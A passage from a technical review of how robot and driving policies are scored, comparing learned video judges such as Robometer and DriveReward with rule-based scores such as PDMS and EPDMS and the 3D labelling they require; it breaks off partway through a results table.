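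Lee and colleagues tested whether judges with lower error train better policies. They took versions of a judge from different stages of its training and used each as the reward in three simulated tasks. Accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. A reliable link would help developers, because measuring error on recordings takes much less work than training a policy. But these judges were mostly versions of one model, trained on the tasks in question, so the result is less useful for choosing between different general judges for a new robot.

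A smaller experiment on a real robot arm supports the same conclusion. The arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel or open a drawer, and neither judge had been trained on these two scenes. The table shows the policy's success over 20 trials after reinforcement learning with each reward.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
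| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, RoboReward and the human differ by two attempts on the drawer task. RoboReward and Gemini differ by eight on the monkey task, which is less likely to be chance. Here, a fairly small judge trained for the job was clearly better for teaching the robot than the Gemini model, although Gemini had also been trained for robotics.

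### Comparing rollouts nobody has graded

ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and RoboReward all need a number for how much progress the robot has made. In a successful video, that number can come from elapsed time or a few marked frames. But when a robot grasps a cup, drops it, tries again and still fails, there is no obvious way to score its progress at each moment, and paying people to do so is expensive. People can much more easily say that a successful attempt at the same task was better than the failed one.

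Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, train on such comparisons as well as on progress. Their dataset, RBM-1M, has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. It includes many failed attempts without grades. Each training example has an instruction and two videos. The model learns to predict progress and success at each frame of the first video, and which of the two videos carries out the instruction better. The total loss is the sum of the three errors:

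L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(preference)

The pairs come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as an expert demonstration and a failure.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The video of the wrong task also gets a progress target of 0.
- A successful video and a partly reversed copy of it, as in ReWiND.

An ungraded failure therefore affects training only through the preference error, so nobody has to assign it a progress score. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

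Robometer takes both videos together as input and predicts the preference through a dedicated output, whereas the 2017 method derived each preference from two separate scores. The comparisons improve Robometer's progress scores indirectly, by changing the features that all three outputs share.

The main test uses 976 new recordings from three universities, made with combinations of robots, cameras and rooms that the judges had not seen. Robometer scored a Kendall's τ of 0.64 for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50, and Robo-Dopamine scored 0.45 without the image of the finished task that it normally gets. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its training method accounts for some of its lead over RoboReward, and its larger dataset accounts for the rest.

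Failure data cannot replace general pretraining, however. ReWiND's small network, trained on the same million trajectories, scored 0.01. In another experiment, fine-tuning on about 11,000 trajectories from RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, raised Robometer's τ from 0.436 to 0.802. The general VLM that Robometer builds on reached only 0.102 after the same training. A laboratory with a modest collection of failures would do better to adapt an existing robot judge than to start from a general model.

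In a real-robot experiment, Robometer's rewards and success signals raised a policy's success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. That error is surprising because RoboReward was trained on mismatched instructions, though the comparison comes from Robometer's developers.

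A judge can also detect failures when it isn't being used to train a robot. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, including 70 failures, Robometer detected them with an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

### What synthetic failures leave out

Every frame in a rewound, relabelled or shortened video comes from a robot that was doing well. These videos never show the cup on its side, nuts on the table or the lid hitting the bowl, so a judge trained only on them has to interpret such failures without having seen any.

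Each method also misses some real failures. A reversed grasp shows a gripper setting a cup down under control, whereas a dropped cup falls and may roll away. A reversed pour shows liquid rising back into the jug. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because a judge will never see such events in use. That reasonably answers the concern about false examples, but the training data still lacks the real failures that rewinding can't produce. A judge might also learn to recognise reversed motion instead of lost progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn in their survey that implausible failures can leave flaws for a policy to exploit.

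Relabelled videos teach a judge to match the video to the exact instruction, but the movement in them is always competent. Shortened videos teach it to recognise unfinished tasks. Neither kind shows the robot spoiling something, so a judge trained only on them may still give a full score to a robot that puts the pepper in the pot but also knocks the pot off the stove.

The clearest evidence of what the synthetic examples contribute comes from RoboReward's own tests. The table shows the smaller model's average error, in grades, after training on different mixtures of data.

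| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from RoboArena are too narrow to teach a general judge, since they all come from one robot platform, and that synthetic failures provide the necessary breadth. Their results only partly support this. On the only episodes with natural failures, the synthetic examples made no useful difference. The failures in the rest of the benchmark come from the same relabelling and cutting procedure as those in the training data, which gives a model trained on that procedure an advantage. The results therefore show that synthetic failures help a judge recognise other synthetic failures on many robots. The benchmark has no natural failures on those robots,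 so it cannot test whether synthetic examples help a judge recognise them.

Robometer's tests fill part of this gap, because their 976 recordings include real failures from several robots. Training on progress alone gave a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons made from successful videos raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64, so the comparisons produced more than two thirds of the improvement. In a simulated test, failed attempts contributed more than comparisons did. Comparisons raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. Training on synthetic failures therefore helps a model judge natural ones, but only actual failures have so far supplied the rest of the improvement. Correlation with time on successful videos hardly changed in the real-robot test (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), so a developer who measured only that would have seen no reason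 to collect failures.

Natural failures are also limited, because they show only the mistakes of the policies that were running, and a better policy will make different ones. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues concede that Robometer may miss rare or task-specific failures outside the common patterns in its data. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to publish the failures they already record during routine work, which would cost much less than staging new ones. They also want simulators and video models to generate more failures as a supplement. They propose using failures from real robots to correct the simulator, using the simulator to produce variations, and then returning the improved judge to real robots, where new kinds of failure will appear.

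### Learning from one robot's own results

A developer who needs a judge for one job can collect exactly the failures that matter by letting the robot try the job and recording how each attempt ends. Physical Intelligence did this for a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso, using a method called RECAP, described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large penalty, −C, at the end of a failure. A value function built on a small VLM takes the current camera images and instruction and learns to predict the total remaining reward. For a robot that always succeeds, that total is minus the number of steps left.

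The value function can reveal the cause of a failure even when people label only the outcome. Suppose C is 1,000 and every attempt lasts another 100 steps after the robot grasps a shirt. If one attempt in ten fails after a firm grasp, the expected total is −100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −200. If half fail after a loose grasp, it is −100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −600. Given enough attempts, the value drops at the loose grasp, long before the shirt slips, as long as the cameras show the difference between the two grasps.

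RECAP then calculates the advantage of each short stretch of action, which measures how much better or worse it went than expected. The advantage is the reward collected during the stretch plus the change in value. If the robot collects a reward of −10 over ten steps while the expected total falls from −300 to −600, the advantage is −10 − 300 = −310. The policy trains on all the recordings, each with a text label saying whether the advantage was above a threshold. Bad actions stay in the training data, and the policy learns from them what the negative label means. When the robot works, the policy's input always contains the positive label. A human operator can also take over during an attempt, and RECAP automatically labels these corrections as positive.

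Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, both on making espresso and on folding varied laundry. A narrower experiment tested whether the method could remove a specific mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

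Rewound video could not have taught this lesson, because the mistake was folding a shirt neatly but with the collar on the wrong side. But the value function is not a general judge, since expected return depends on the policy that continues the task. Amin and colleagues update it with new attempts in each round, and box assembly took 960 attempts per round. People still have to label the outcome and reset the scene each time, and general-purpose judges are supposed to save that labour.

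## The case for rules over measured state, and the 3D labels they need

A written rule can mark outcomes, a job RECAP leaves to people. If a program has the exact positions of a cube and a plate, it can check whether the cube rests on the plate, and it always returns the same verdict for the same positions. Anyone who doubts the verdict can read the rule and find the condition that failed. For some rules, engineers can prove that a robot will never break them. Outside a simulator, however, someone or something has to measure the positions.

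### Goal checks in simulators

The simplest rule is a true-or-false test on the state of the scene, and Wan and colleagues describe how much robotics research depends on such tests. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot policies, defines each task's goal as such a test and reports the share of episodes that pass. MimicGen turns a few human demonstrations into thousands of varied simulated trials and keeps only those that pass. SimpleVLA-RL uses the test result as its only reward, one bit per episode. Its policy reached near-perfect success starting from a single demonstration per task.

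These tests take almost no computation, because the simulator already holds every position. But a goal check usually covers only the final state, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the plate still passes. A mistake in the check also distorts every result on the benchmark. Wan and colleagues note that researchers report the error rate of these checks far less often than the success rates of the policies.

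### Margins, predictions and proofs

A rule can also cover the whole motion. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, at least once, or in a certain order. One version, Signal Temporal Logic, returns a number called the satisfaction margin, which is positive if the robot kept the rule, negative if it broke it, and larger the further the robot stayed from the limit.

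Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. Closing at 0.10 m gives a margin of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and closing at 0.30 m gives −0.05. A second rule might require the gripper to always stay at least 0.10 m from a glass. If its distance from the glass is 0.30, 0.14 and 0.22 m at three moments, the margins are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.12. A rule that must always hold takes the lowest of these, 0.04. Two rules joined by "and" also take the lower margin, so the gripper that closed at 0.10 m gets 0.04 overall. Anyone can trace that score to the near miss with the glass at the second moment.

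Because the margin is a number, it can serve as a dense reward. TGPO splits a formula into subgoals and constraints and rewards progress through them. A margin can also give early warning. ConformalSTL predicts the robot's next states, computes the margin of the predicted path and allows for prediction error based on earlier cases with known outcomes. If the predicted margin is 0.04 and 95% of earlier errors were below 0.06, the true margin could be as low as −0.02, so the system should raise an alarm. The 95% figure holds only if new cases resemble the earlier ones.

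Some methods go further and prove safety in advance. A control barrier function defines a set of safe states and overrides any command that would take the robot out of it. The proof covers every motion that the model of the robot's dynamics allows. Before the robot moves, reachability-based trajectory design computes every state the robot could reach while following any of a family of paths, allowing for tracking errors. Every path ends with the robot braking to a stop, so the robot always has a verified plan to fall back on. The method is conservative and rejects some safe paths.

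These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the robot, so they hold for the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. Approximations can also invalidate them. PNCBF represents its barrier function with a neural network, and Wan and colleagues point out that its experiments omit the check that would extend the guarantee to the network.

### Reward code written by language models

Someone has to write a rule for every task, which is a large part of why researchers turned to learned judges. Language models can now do much of the writing. Wan and colleagues describe how Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, works:

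1. A language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python.
2. The system trains a policy with each candidate.
3. It ranks the candidates by how well their policies do on the simulator's own measure of success.
4. The language model modifies the best candidate, and the cycle repeats.

Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. The ranking step matters most. In Eureka's loop, the pixel-counting program that GPT-5.3 wrote for Memmel and colleagues would have trained a robot to wave its arm, and the ranking would have eliminated that program. Eureka therefore automates writing the formula that guides learning, but it still relies on a correct measure of success that someone else wrote. Code-as-Monitor has a language model write checks that run while a robot works. No such measure exists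 in that setting, and Code-as-Monitor tests only that the code runs.

### How PDMS scores a planned path

The most widely used rule-based score in driving is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) use in *NAVSIM*, a benchmark built on 120 hours of recorded driving. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured how far a planned path strayed from the human driver's, which penalises a car for safely passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the human. NAVSIM instead simulates the planned path and scores the outcome.

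The planner receives sensor data for one moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along it in steps of a tenth of a second. All other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. A program computes five subscores from 0 to 1:

- **No at-fault collision (NC)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
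- **Drivable area compliance (DAC)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- **Ego progress (EP)** is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of the greatest safe distance. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything in the scene.
- **Time to collision (TTC)** is 0 if, at any step, the car would hit something within a set time by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
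- **Comfort (C)** is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.

The two safety terms multiply a weighted average of the other three:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Suppose a car approaches a cyclist from behind. On one trajectory, it slows down, passes at a safe distance and makes 80% of the possible progress. It scores 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 11/12, or 0.92. On another, it keeps its speed, makes full progress and hits the cyclist. NC and TTC are both 0, so it scores 0 × 1 × (5 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0. Without the first two factors, it would score 7/12, or 0.58. A car that never moves also scores 0.58, because it loses only the points for progress.

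The published results for human drivers confirm the formula. They averaged 87.5% on progress, 99.9% on comfort and 100% on everything else, which gives (5 × 0.875 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.999) / 12 = 0.948, matching the reported PDMS of 94.8 out of 100. Human drivers lose points mainly because PDM-Closed would have driven further. The best planners are now close to the human score; *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.0.

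A score for a fixed four-second plan is useful only if it predicts how a planner drives when it can keep correcting itself. Dauner and colleagues tested this with 151 planners in nuPlan, a simulator where planners replan ten times a second. For all five types of planner, PDMS agreed with the simulator results better than a score based on distance from the human path did. The weights in PDMS seem to matter little, since the top three entries in the first NAVSIM competition kept their ranks with equal weights. Scoring is also deterministic, so the same output always gets the same score.

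The rules can also serve as the reward in training. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their planner, ZTRS, a fixed set of 16,384 trajectories to choose from. They scored every trajectory in every training scene with an extended version of PDMS, and trained the planner to choose the ones that scored well. ZTRS never had to copy the human driver in a scene, although the set of trajectories came from clustering human driving. On a hard test set it beat a strong planner by 2.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the image network. Li and colleagues argue that good results on HUGSIM, a separate simulator, show that ZTRS did not merely exploit its reward. However, HUGSIM's score uses several of the same rules, so it cannot detect faults that those rules miss.

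### What NAVSIM v2 changes

Dauner and colleagues list some of these omissions themselves. PDMS ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it doesn't blame the car for collisions from behind. Because the rules are explicit, others could repair some of the gaps. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2 with an extended score, EPDMS:

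EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new multiplying terms check the direction of travel (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The average now includes lane keeping (LK). It also replaces the old comfort score with HC, which accounts for the car's recent motion, and EC, which penalises abrupt changes between successive plans. The other vehicles now react to the car.

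Another change allows for rules that good drivers sometimes break, for example by entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) defines the score, the planner gets full marks for any rule the human driver broke in the same scene. This also prevents some labelling errors from counting against the planner. Cao and colleagues concede that it can hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes.

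NAVSIM v2 also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Before any test, a program reconstructs each scene in 3D and renders camera images from places where the car might be four seconds later. The planner plans again from each one. The benchmark averages the scores of these follow-up plans, giving the most weight to those that start nearest the end of the first plan, and multiplies the first plan's score by that average. If the first plan scores 0.9, and two follow-up plans with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.8 and 0, the result is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0) ≈ 0.50.

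Each scene has an average of 12 follow-up views, so it takes an average of 13 calls to the planner, compared with 80 in nuPlan. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan results, and a single stage explained about 70%. Cao and colleagues have not yet compared the two-stage score with the performance of real cars.

Written rules give repeatable scores only if everyone runs the same version. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of numpy, a standard Python library, can change the results. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores computed before and after a correction to the human-driver filter. In March 2026, the best planner working from sensor data had an EPDMS of 54.5 on the official two-stage leaderboard, while Sun and colleagues reported 90.1 for their planner that year. Most of that gap almost certainly comes from differences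 in the test, since many researchers compute EPDMS on easier scenes and without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage.

### What the rules have to be given

None of these scores can be computed from a video alone. For driving, the program needs:

- a 3D box around every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and obstacle, giving its position, size and heading
- tracks, which link the boxes of the same object over the following seconds
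- a map of the drivable area, the lanes, their directions and the route, along with the state of the traffic lights

To score a robot arm, a rule-based scorer needs the position and orientation of every relevant object, the angles of the robot's joints, and a record of what touches what. Some rules also need forces. The scorer needs this information even if the policy acts from camera images without it. A car on a new road has no labelled 3D boxes to score against, so developers also train networks to estimate such scores from camera images.

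Errors in the labels become errors in the score, and multiplication makes them large. If a car passes a parked van with 20 cm to spare, but the van's box is 25 cm too wide on that side, the program records a collision and a trajectory that deserved 0.92 gets 0. If the box is too narrow, the program can miss a real scrape.

NAVSIM's developers removed every scene in which the human driver's own trajectory scored below 0.8, partly to remove inaccurate boxes. This filter and the removal of trivial scenes raised the average human score from 91% to 95%. But the filter catches only errors that affect the human's path, so an inaccurate box on the other side of the road can still distort the score of a planner that goes that way. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge remaining noise in the boxes and vehicle positions, missing object classes and a lack of data on road elevation.

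### How people label a scene in 3D

Most 3D labels for driving start from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. To label a car, an annotator typically draws a rectangle around its points as seen from above, adds an arrow for its direction, and then sets the top and bottom of the box. Lee, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation*, explain that this is slow because the annotator keeps switching between different tasks and has to imagine the parts of the car that the sensor didn't record, since it captures only the near side.

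The only published timing found for labelling 3D boxes comes from SUN RGB-D, an indoor dataset whose developers spent 2,051 hours on 64,595 objects, or 114 seconds per box. A box on a flat image takes about 35 seconds. Newer projects still need a lot of labour. *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026) describes a dataset recorded by a mobile robot, for which sixteen people drew and corrected the boxes and four more checked them, over about eight months.

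A box says nothing about the shape of what is inside it, and boxes do not cover walls, kerbs or bushes. Occupancy labels do. They divide the whole space into small cubes, called voxels, and mark each as empty or as part of something. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOccupancy*, made such labels for nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They used voxels 20 cm wide over an area of about 100 by 100 m and a height of 8 m. That makes 10.5 million voxels per frame, of which about 400,000 are occupied. They call direct labelling by hand "almost unfeasible", and built the labels in stages:

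1. A program merges LiDAR scans from many moments, so that points missing from one scan appear in another. It lines up the points of each moving object by using its hand-drawn boxes.
2. Each occupied voxel takes its class, such as "car" or "pavement", from LiDAR points that people had already labelled.
3. A neural network trained on these incomplete labels fills in some of the voxels that are still empty.
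4. People correct the result, using a 3D view alongside the camera images.

The corrections took about 4,000 hours for roughly 34,000 frames, or seven minutes per frame, on top of the earlier work on boxes and points. The review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) notes that later datasets have rarely repeated this step because of its cost. *SuperQuadricOcc* (2025) describes Occ3D as the most widely used nuScenes occupancy dataset for testing self-supervised models. Occ3D refines its merged scans by reasoning about hidden surfaces and using the images.

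The shortcuts introduce their own errors. People drew boxes in nuScenes only for key frames half a second apart. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) describes filling the gaps by assuming that objects move in a straight line at constant speed between key frames. Collision checks most need to be right when a car brakes hard, but at 6 m/s² this assumption puts the car up to 6 × 0.5² / 8 = 0.19 m from its true position, almost the width of a voxel.

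### Cloth, liquids, glass and contact

Driving is the easier case for 3D labels, because vehicles are rigid and it rarely matters whether a gap is 40 or 41 cm. Robots in homes and factories handle objects that 3D bounding boxes describe poorly.

A box has nine numbers, three each for position, size and rotation. They give a program most of the information it needs about a mug, but little about a towel, which can be folded or crumpled inside the same box. The T-shirts in RECAP's experiment would have had nearly identical boxes whether the collar faced up or down. A liquid has no fixed shape, and a rule about how much a robot poured needs a volume or a weight. Glass is hard even to measure, because LiDAR and many depth cameras rely on light bouncing back from a surface. Much of the light passes through glass, so the measured points may lie on the wall behind it, leaving annotators with nothing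 to draw a box around.

Contact is difficult even with rigid, opaque objects. A cube resting on a plate and a cube held a millimetre above it have the same label, for practical purposes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain, and that a closed gripper doesn't prove a secure grasp. Human annotators also slow down where objects touch. *From CAD models to soft point cloud labels* (2023) reports an average of 42.8 minutes to label a point cloud of industrial parts. The time depended less on the number of points than on the complexity and ambiguity of the area where a hook met the workpiece.

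### Labels without annotators

A program that used computer models of the parts labelled the same industrial point clouds in an average of 31.8 seconds each. Many factories have such models, so they could realistically use automatic labelling. On a street or in a kitchen, the labelling system first has to work out what the objects are.

Earlier systems split the labelling between a person and a network. In the method of Lee, Walsh and colleagues, an annotator clicks once on each car and a network draws the box, at 3.7 seconds per car. The network was trained on thousands of hand-drawn boxes, so the method speeds up further labelling but still needs hand-drawn labels to start with.

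Newer systems use vision foundation models in place of the clicks. *OpenBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find objects in camera images, then matches the objects to LiDAR points. It fits each box according to whether the object is rigid, whether it is moving, and how big its class usually is. *AmodalBox* (2026) generates a 3D model of each object to estimate the parts that the sensors missed. It labelled the nuScenes training set in about 50 hours on four Nvidia B200 processors.

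Label quality is still far below what a collision check needs. In a test on 50 nuScenes scenes, AmodalBox reached a mean average precision of 31.4 out of 100, a measure that falls with both missed and false boxes. Merging duplicates reduced the number of boxes per frame from 18.7 to 13.8, which matters because each extra box could cause a false collision with a planned path.

For now, automatic labels are more useful as a first draft. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses a VLM to identify a car's make, model and generation, and uses these to get its dimensions. Human labellers then start from a box of the right size, even if the sensor recorded only one corner of the car. The method suits VLMs because their general knowledge makes them more likely to recognise a common car than to judge a distance to within 20 cm.

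If a foundation model supplies the labels and nobody checks them, the score is no longer a rule over measured state. The formula is still easy to inspect, but its inputs are a network's predictions. If the policy uses the same foundation model, the policy and the labels could both miss the same object, and the score would not penalize the mistake.

### Labels from a simulator

In a simulator, the rules work without any annotation, but the results may not carry over to the real world. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, notes that CARLA, a long-established driving simulator, looks different enough from reality to hinder direct transfer of policies trained there.

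Reconstructing scenes from real recordings narrows the visual gap. Cao and colleagues measured the remaining gap by showing a planner trained only on real images rendered versions of the same scenes. The overlap between the planner's map of the road and surrounding objects and the true map fell from 46.0% to 37.6%, but its driving score (EPDMS) fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When the scenes were rendered from new positions, the score dropped to 44.2 although the map was almost as accurate as before, so the drop came mostly from the unfamiliar situations. This is good evidence that rendered scenes can be used to score planners, but it covers only one planner, and the reconstruction takes one to two hours per scene.

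For robot arms, a simulator needs accurate physics as well as realistic images. An exact contact reading is of little use if the simulated cloth slides where real cloth would catch. To limit the resulting error, Wan and colleagues' SureSim pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between them.

### Does credibility fall as verdicts get cheaper?

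A simulator's goal check is exact and takes almost no resources, so it fits poorly with the main claim of Wan and colleagues' survey, that credibility falls as availability rises across four sources of verdicts. The sources are people, rules, learned judges, and signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. Wan and colleagues call a verdict more available if it takes fewer resources, comes earlier or comes more often, and more credible if a high score reveals more about the task.

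Judging the actual goal more directly tends to take more work. A person watching a robot can judge whether it achieved the goal, but this takes a lot of human time. A policy's confidence takes almost no work to obtain, but a policy can be confident while it fails. Rules fit this pattern only if we count the work of measuring the state. A simulator provides the state automatically, but labelling it in nuScenes took thousands of hours.

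The driving scores that require more data and rendering predict closed-loop results better. Distance from the human path requires only a recording of that path, and Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and closed-loop results. A single-stage rule score also requires boxes and maps, and explains about 70% of the variation in those results. The two-stage score adds hours of rendering and explains about 80%.

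Learned judges fit this claim less well. Robometer detected failures far better than GPT-5 mini, which is also a learned judge, and its verdicts were no rarer or later. Its advantage came from its training recordings, and one could count those as part of what the improvement required, as with the labels in nuScenes. But if all earlier work and spending count, the claim becomes very hard to refute, because almost any improvement to a judge takes someone's time or money.

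Wan and colleagues also have no numerical scale for availability or credibility, and the systems they compare worked on different tasks. Their claim is a sensible warning to look for hidden work behind a verdict that seems easy to obtain, but nobody has yet measured whether it holds generally. A direct test would have all four sources judge the same rollouts, and would count the hours of labelling, training and setup each source required.

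## The case for learned judges of driving

A VLM that judged planned paths from camera images would need no 3D labels once trained, and it could apply general knowledge about traffic that the written rules leave out.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, point out that PDMS, the rule-based score of the NAVSIM benchmark, does not check for red lights, solid lines or compliance with navigation commands. In one of their examples, the car should merge right onto a side road but drives straight on. It can still get a high score because it hits nothing and breaks no law. The extended score, EPDMS, checks traffic lights and lane keeping but needs labels for both.

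Rare events also cause problems for hand-built metrics. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, note that time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, for example. They also note that PDMS heavily penalises leaving the road, even when a driver swerves partly off it to avoid an accident. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) likewise describes hand-built driving rewards as hard to transfer to new situations.

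A learned judge still needs examples of correct verdicts. In DriveReward, most come from the rule itself and some from a larger VLM. Other researchers use human choices.

### How DriveReward labels a path

Recorded driving contains few bad paths, so a judge trained on it alone would rarely see a mistake. For each NAVSIM training scene, Chen and colleagues therefore collect candidate paths from three sources:

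- the path that the human driver took
- a library of possible movements, from which a program retrieves paths that fit the car's current motion
- existing planners, whose mistakes differ from those of people

Each path gets seven labels. Five are the PDMS subscores for collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort, which a program computes from NAVSIM's 3D annotations. The sixth, command following, is 1 if the path ends within a set sideways distance of the human path's endpoint, and 0 otherwise. About 30% of the paths get a 0.

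The seventh label, legality, is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general VLM, assigns this label from the front camera image and also writes an explanation of the path's other scores.

A program draws hints on the image before Qwen receives it. A green line shows the path, red points show collisions, and magenta points show where the car leaves the drivable area. Blue boxes mark the vehicles it hits, and yellow boxes mark the places where it leaves the road. The hints come from exact calculations, so Qwen only has to explain a collision, not find it. The judge later trains on the same images without the hints.

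The hints are less useful for judging legality, because they show where the car would go but not which light is red or which line is solid. Chen and colleagues describe no human check of these labels, which is a weakness. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, 2026) found that VLMs often produce plausible driving decisions from language patterns instead of visual evidence. Some gave confident recommendations even when they were given no image.

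### The accuracy of a small judge

The judge, DriveReward-1B, has a billion parameters. It receives the front camera image, the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and the path to assess. It writes out its reasoning before giving the scores. It also has an extra module for learning geometry from a vision foundation model. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 800,000 questions and answers about driving, then on their labelled paths.

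They tested it on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set, alongside six open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters that had no training on this task. Each row of the table gives the best result from any of the six.

| Judgement | Best untrained VLM | DriveReward-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, accuracy | 64.2% | 80.6% |
| Drivable area, accuracy | 63.9% | 81.2% |
| Command following, accuracy | 80.1% | 99.9% |
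| Legality, accuracy | 80.6% | 97.6% |
| Progress from 0 to 1, average error | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The small judge is clearly better, but the models it was compared with did poorly. A program that always answered 0.5 for progress could never be off by more than 0.5, so it would have beaten all six untrained models. The paper's abstract mentions proprietary VLMs, but the results include none, so they don't show how the judge compares with the strongest general models.

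The 97.6% figure for legality measures agreement with Qwen's labels, so any mistakes the judge learned from Qwen would count as correct. Violations are also rare in the data, so a judge that called every path legal would score well.

The collision and drivable-area results matter most, because one wrong verdict on either can reduce a good path's PDMS to 0 or give a crash a high score. The judge gets each wrong about one time in five. If the errors were independent, about 35% of paths would have at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.806 × 0.812).

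### Training a planner on the learned score

Even a judge with this many errors can provide a useful reward, because training averages over many paths. Chen and colleagues trained three planners on the judge's predicted PDMS, and the planners' true PDMS rose from 80.8 to 82.2, from 85.6 to 86.8 and from 89.1 to 90.7. The paper also reports that training the first two with the rule itself brought them to 83.3 and 87.9. If both experiments started from the same versions of the planners, the learned reward produced slightly more than half the improvement that the rule did.

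Bench2Drive is a harder test, because the car drives in the CARLA simulator and its actions change what happens next. The judge had been trained only on real recordings, not simulated images. All the policies in the table started from the same imitation-trained planner.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
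| Learned PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Rule plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The learned reward achieved about three quarters of the rule's gain in driving score and 60% of its gain in success rate. This is the best evidence for DriveReward, because a developer without 3D labels could not have used the rule.

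Comfort fell sharply with every reward. The judge's errors can't be the main reason, because the exact rule reduced comfort even more. PDMS includes comfort, but Chen and colleagues note that almost every path in their data gets the full score for it. The comfort term therefore probably did little to encourage smooth driving.

The last row combines the rule with the two scores that PDMS lacks:

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16

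CF is command following, LG is legality, and the other terms are those of PDMS. The combination had the highest driving score, so the judge can help even where the rule is available. But the formula gives traffic law little weight. Running a red light lowers LG from 1 to 0, which reduces the score by at most 2/16, or 0.125, whereas the same violation in EPDMS reduces the whole score to 0.

### Choosing among four paths

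The judge did much worse at selection. AdaThinkDrive, an existing planner, proposed four paths per scene, and the judge chose one. The table compares its choices with the planner's usual output and with a perfect selector, which always picks the path with the highest true PDMS.

| Score | Planner alone | Judge's choice | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
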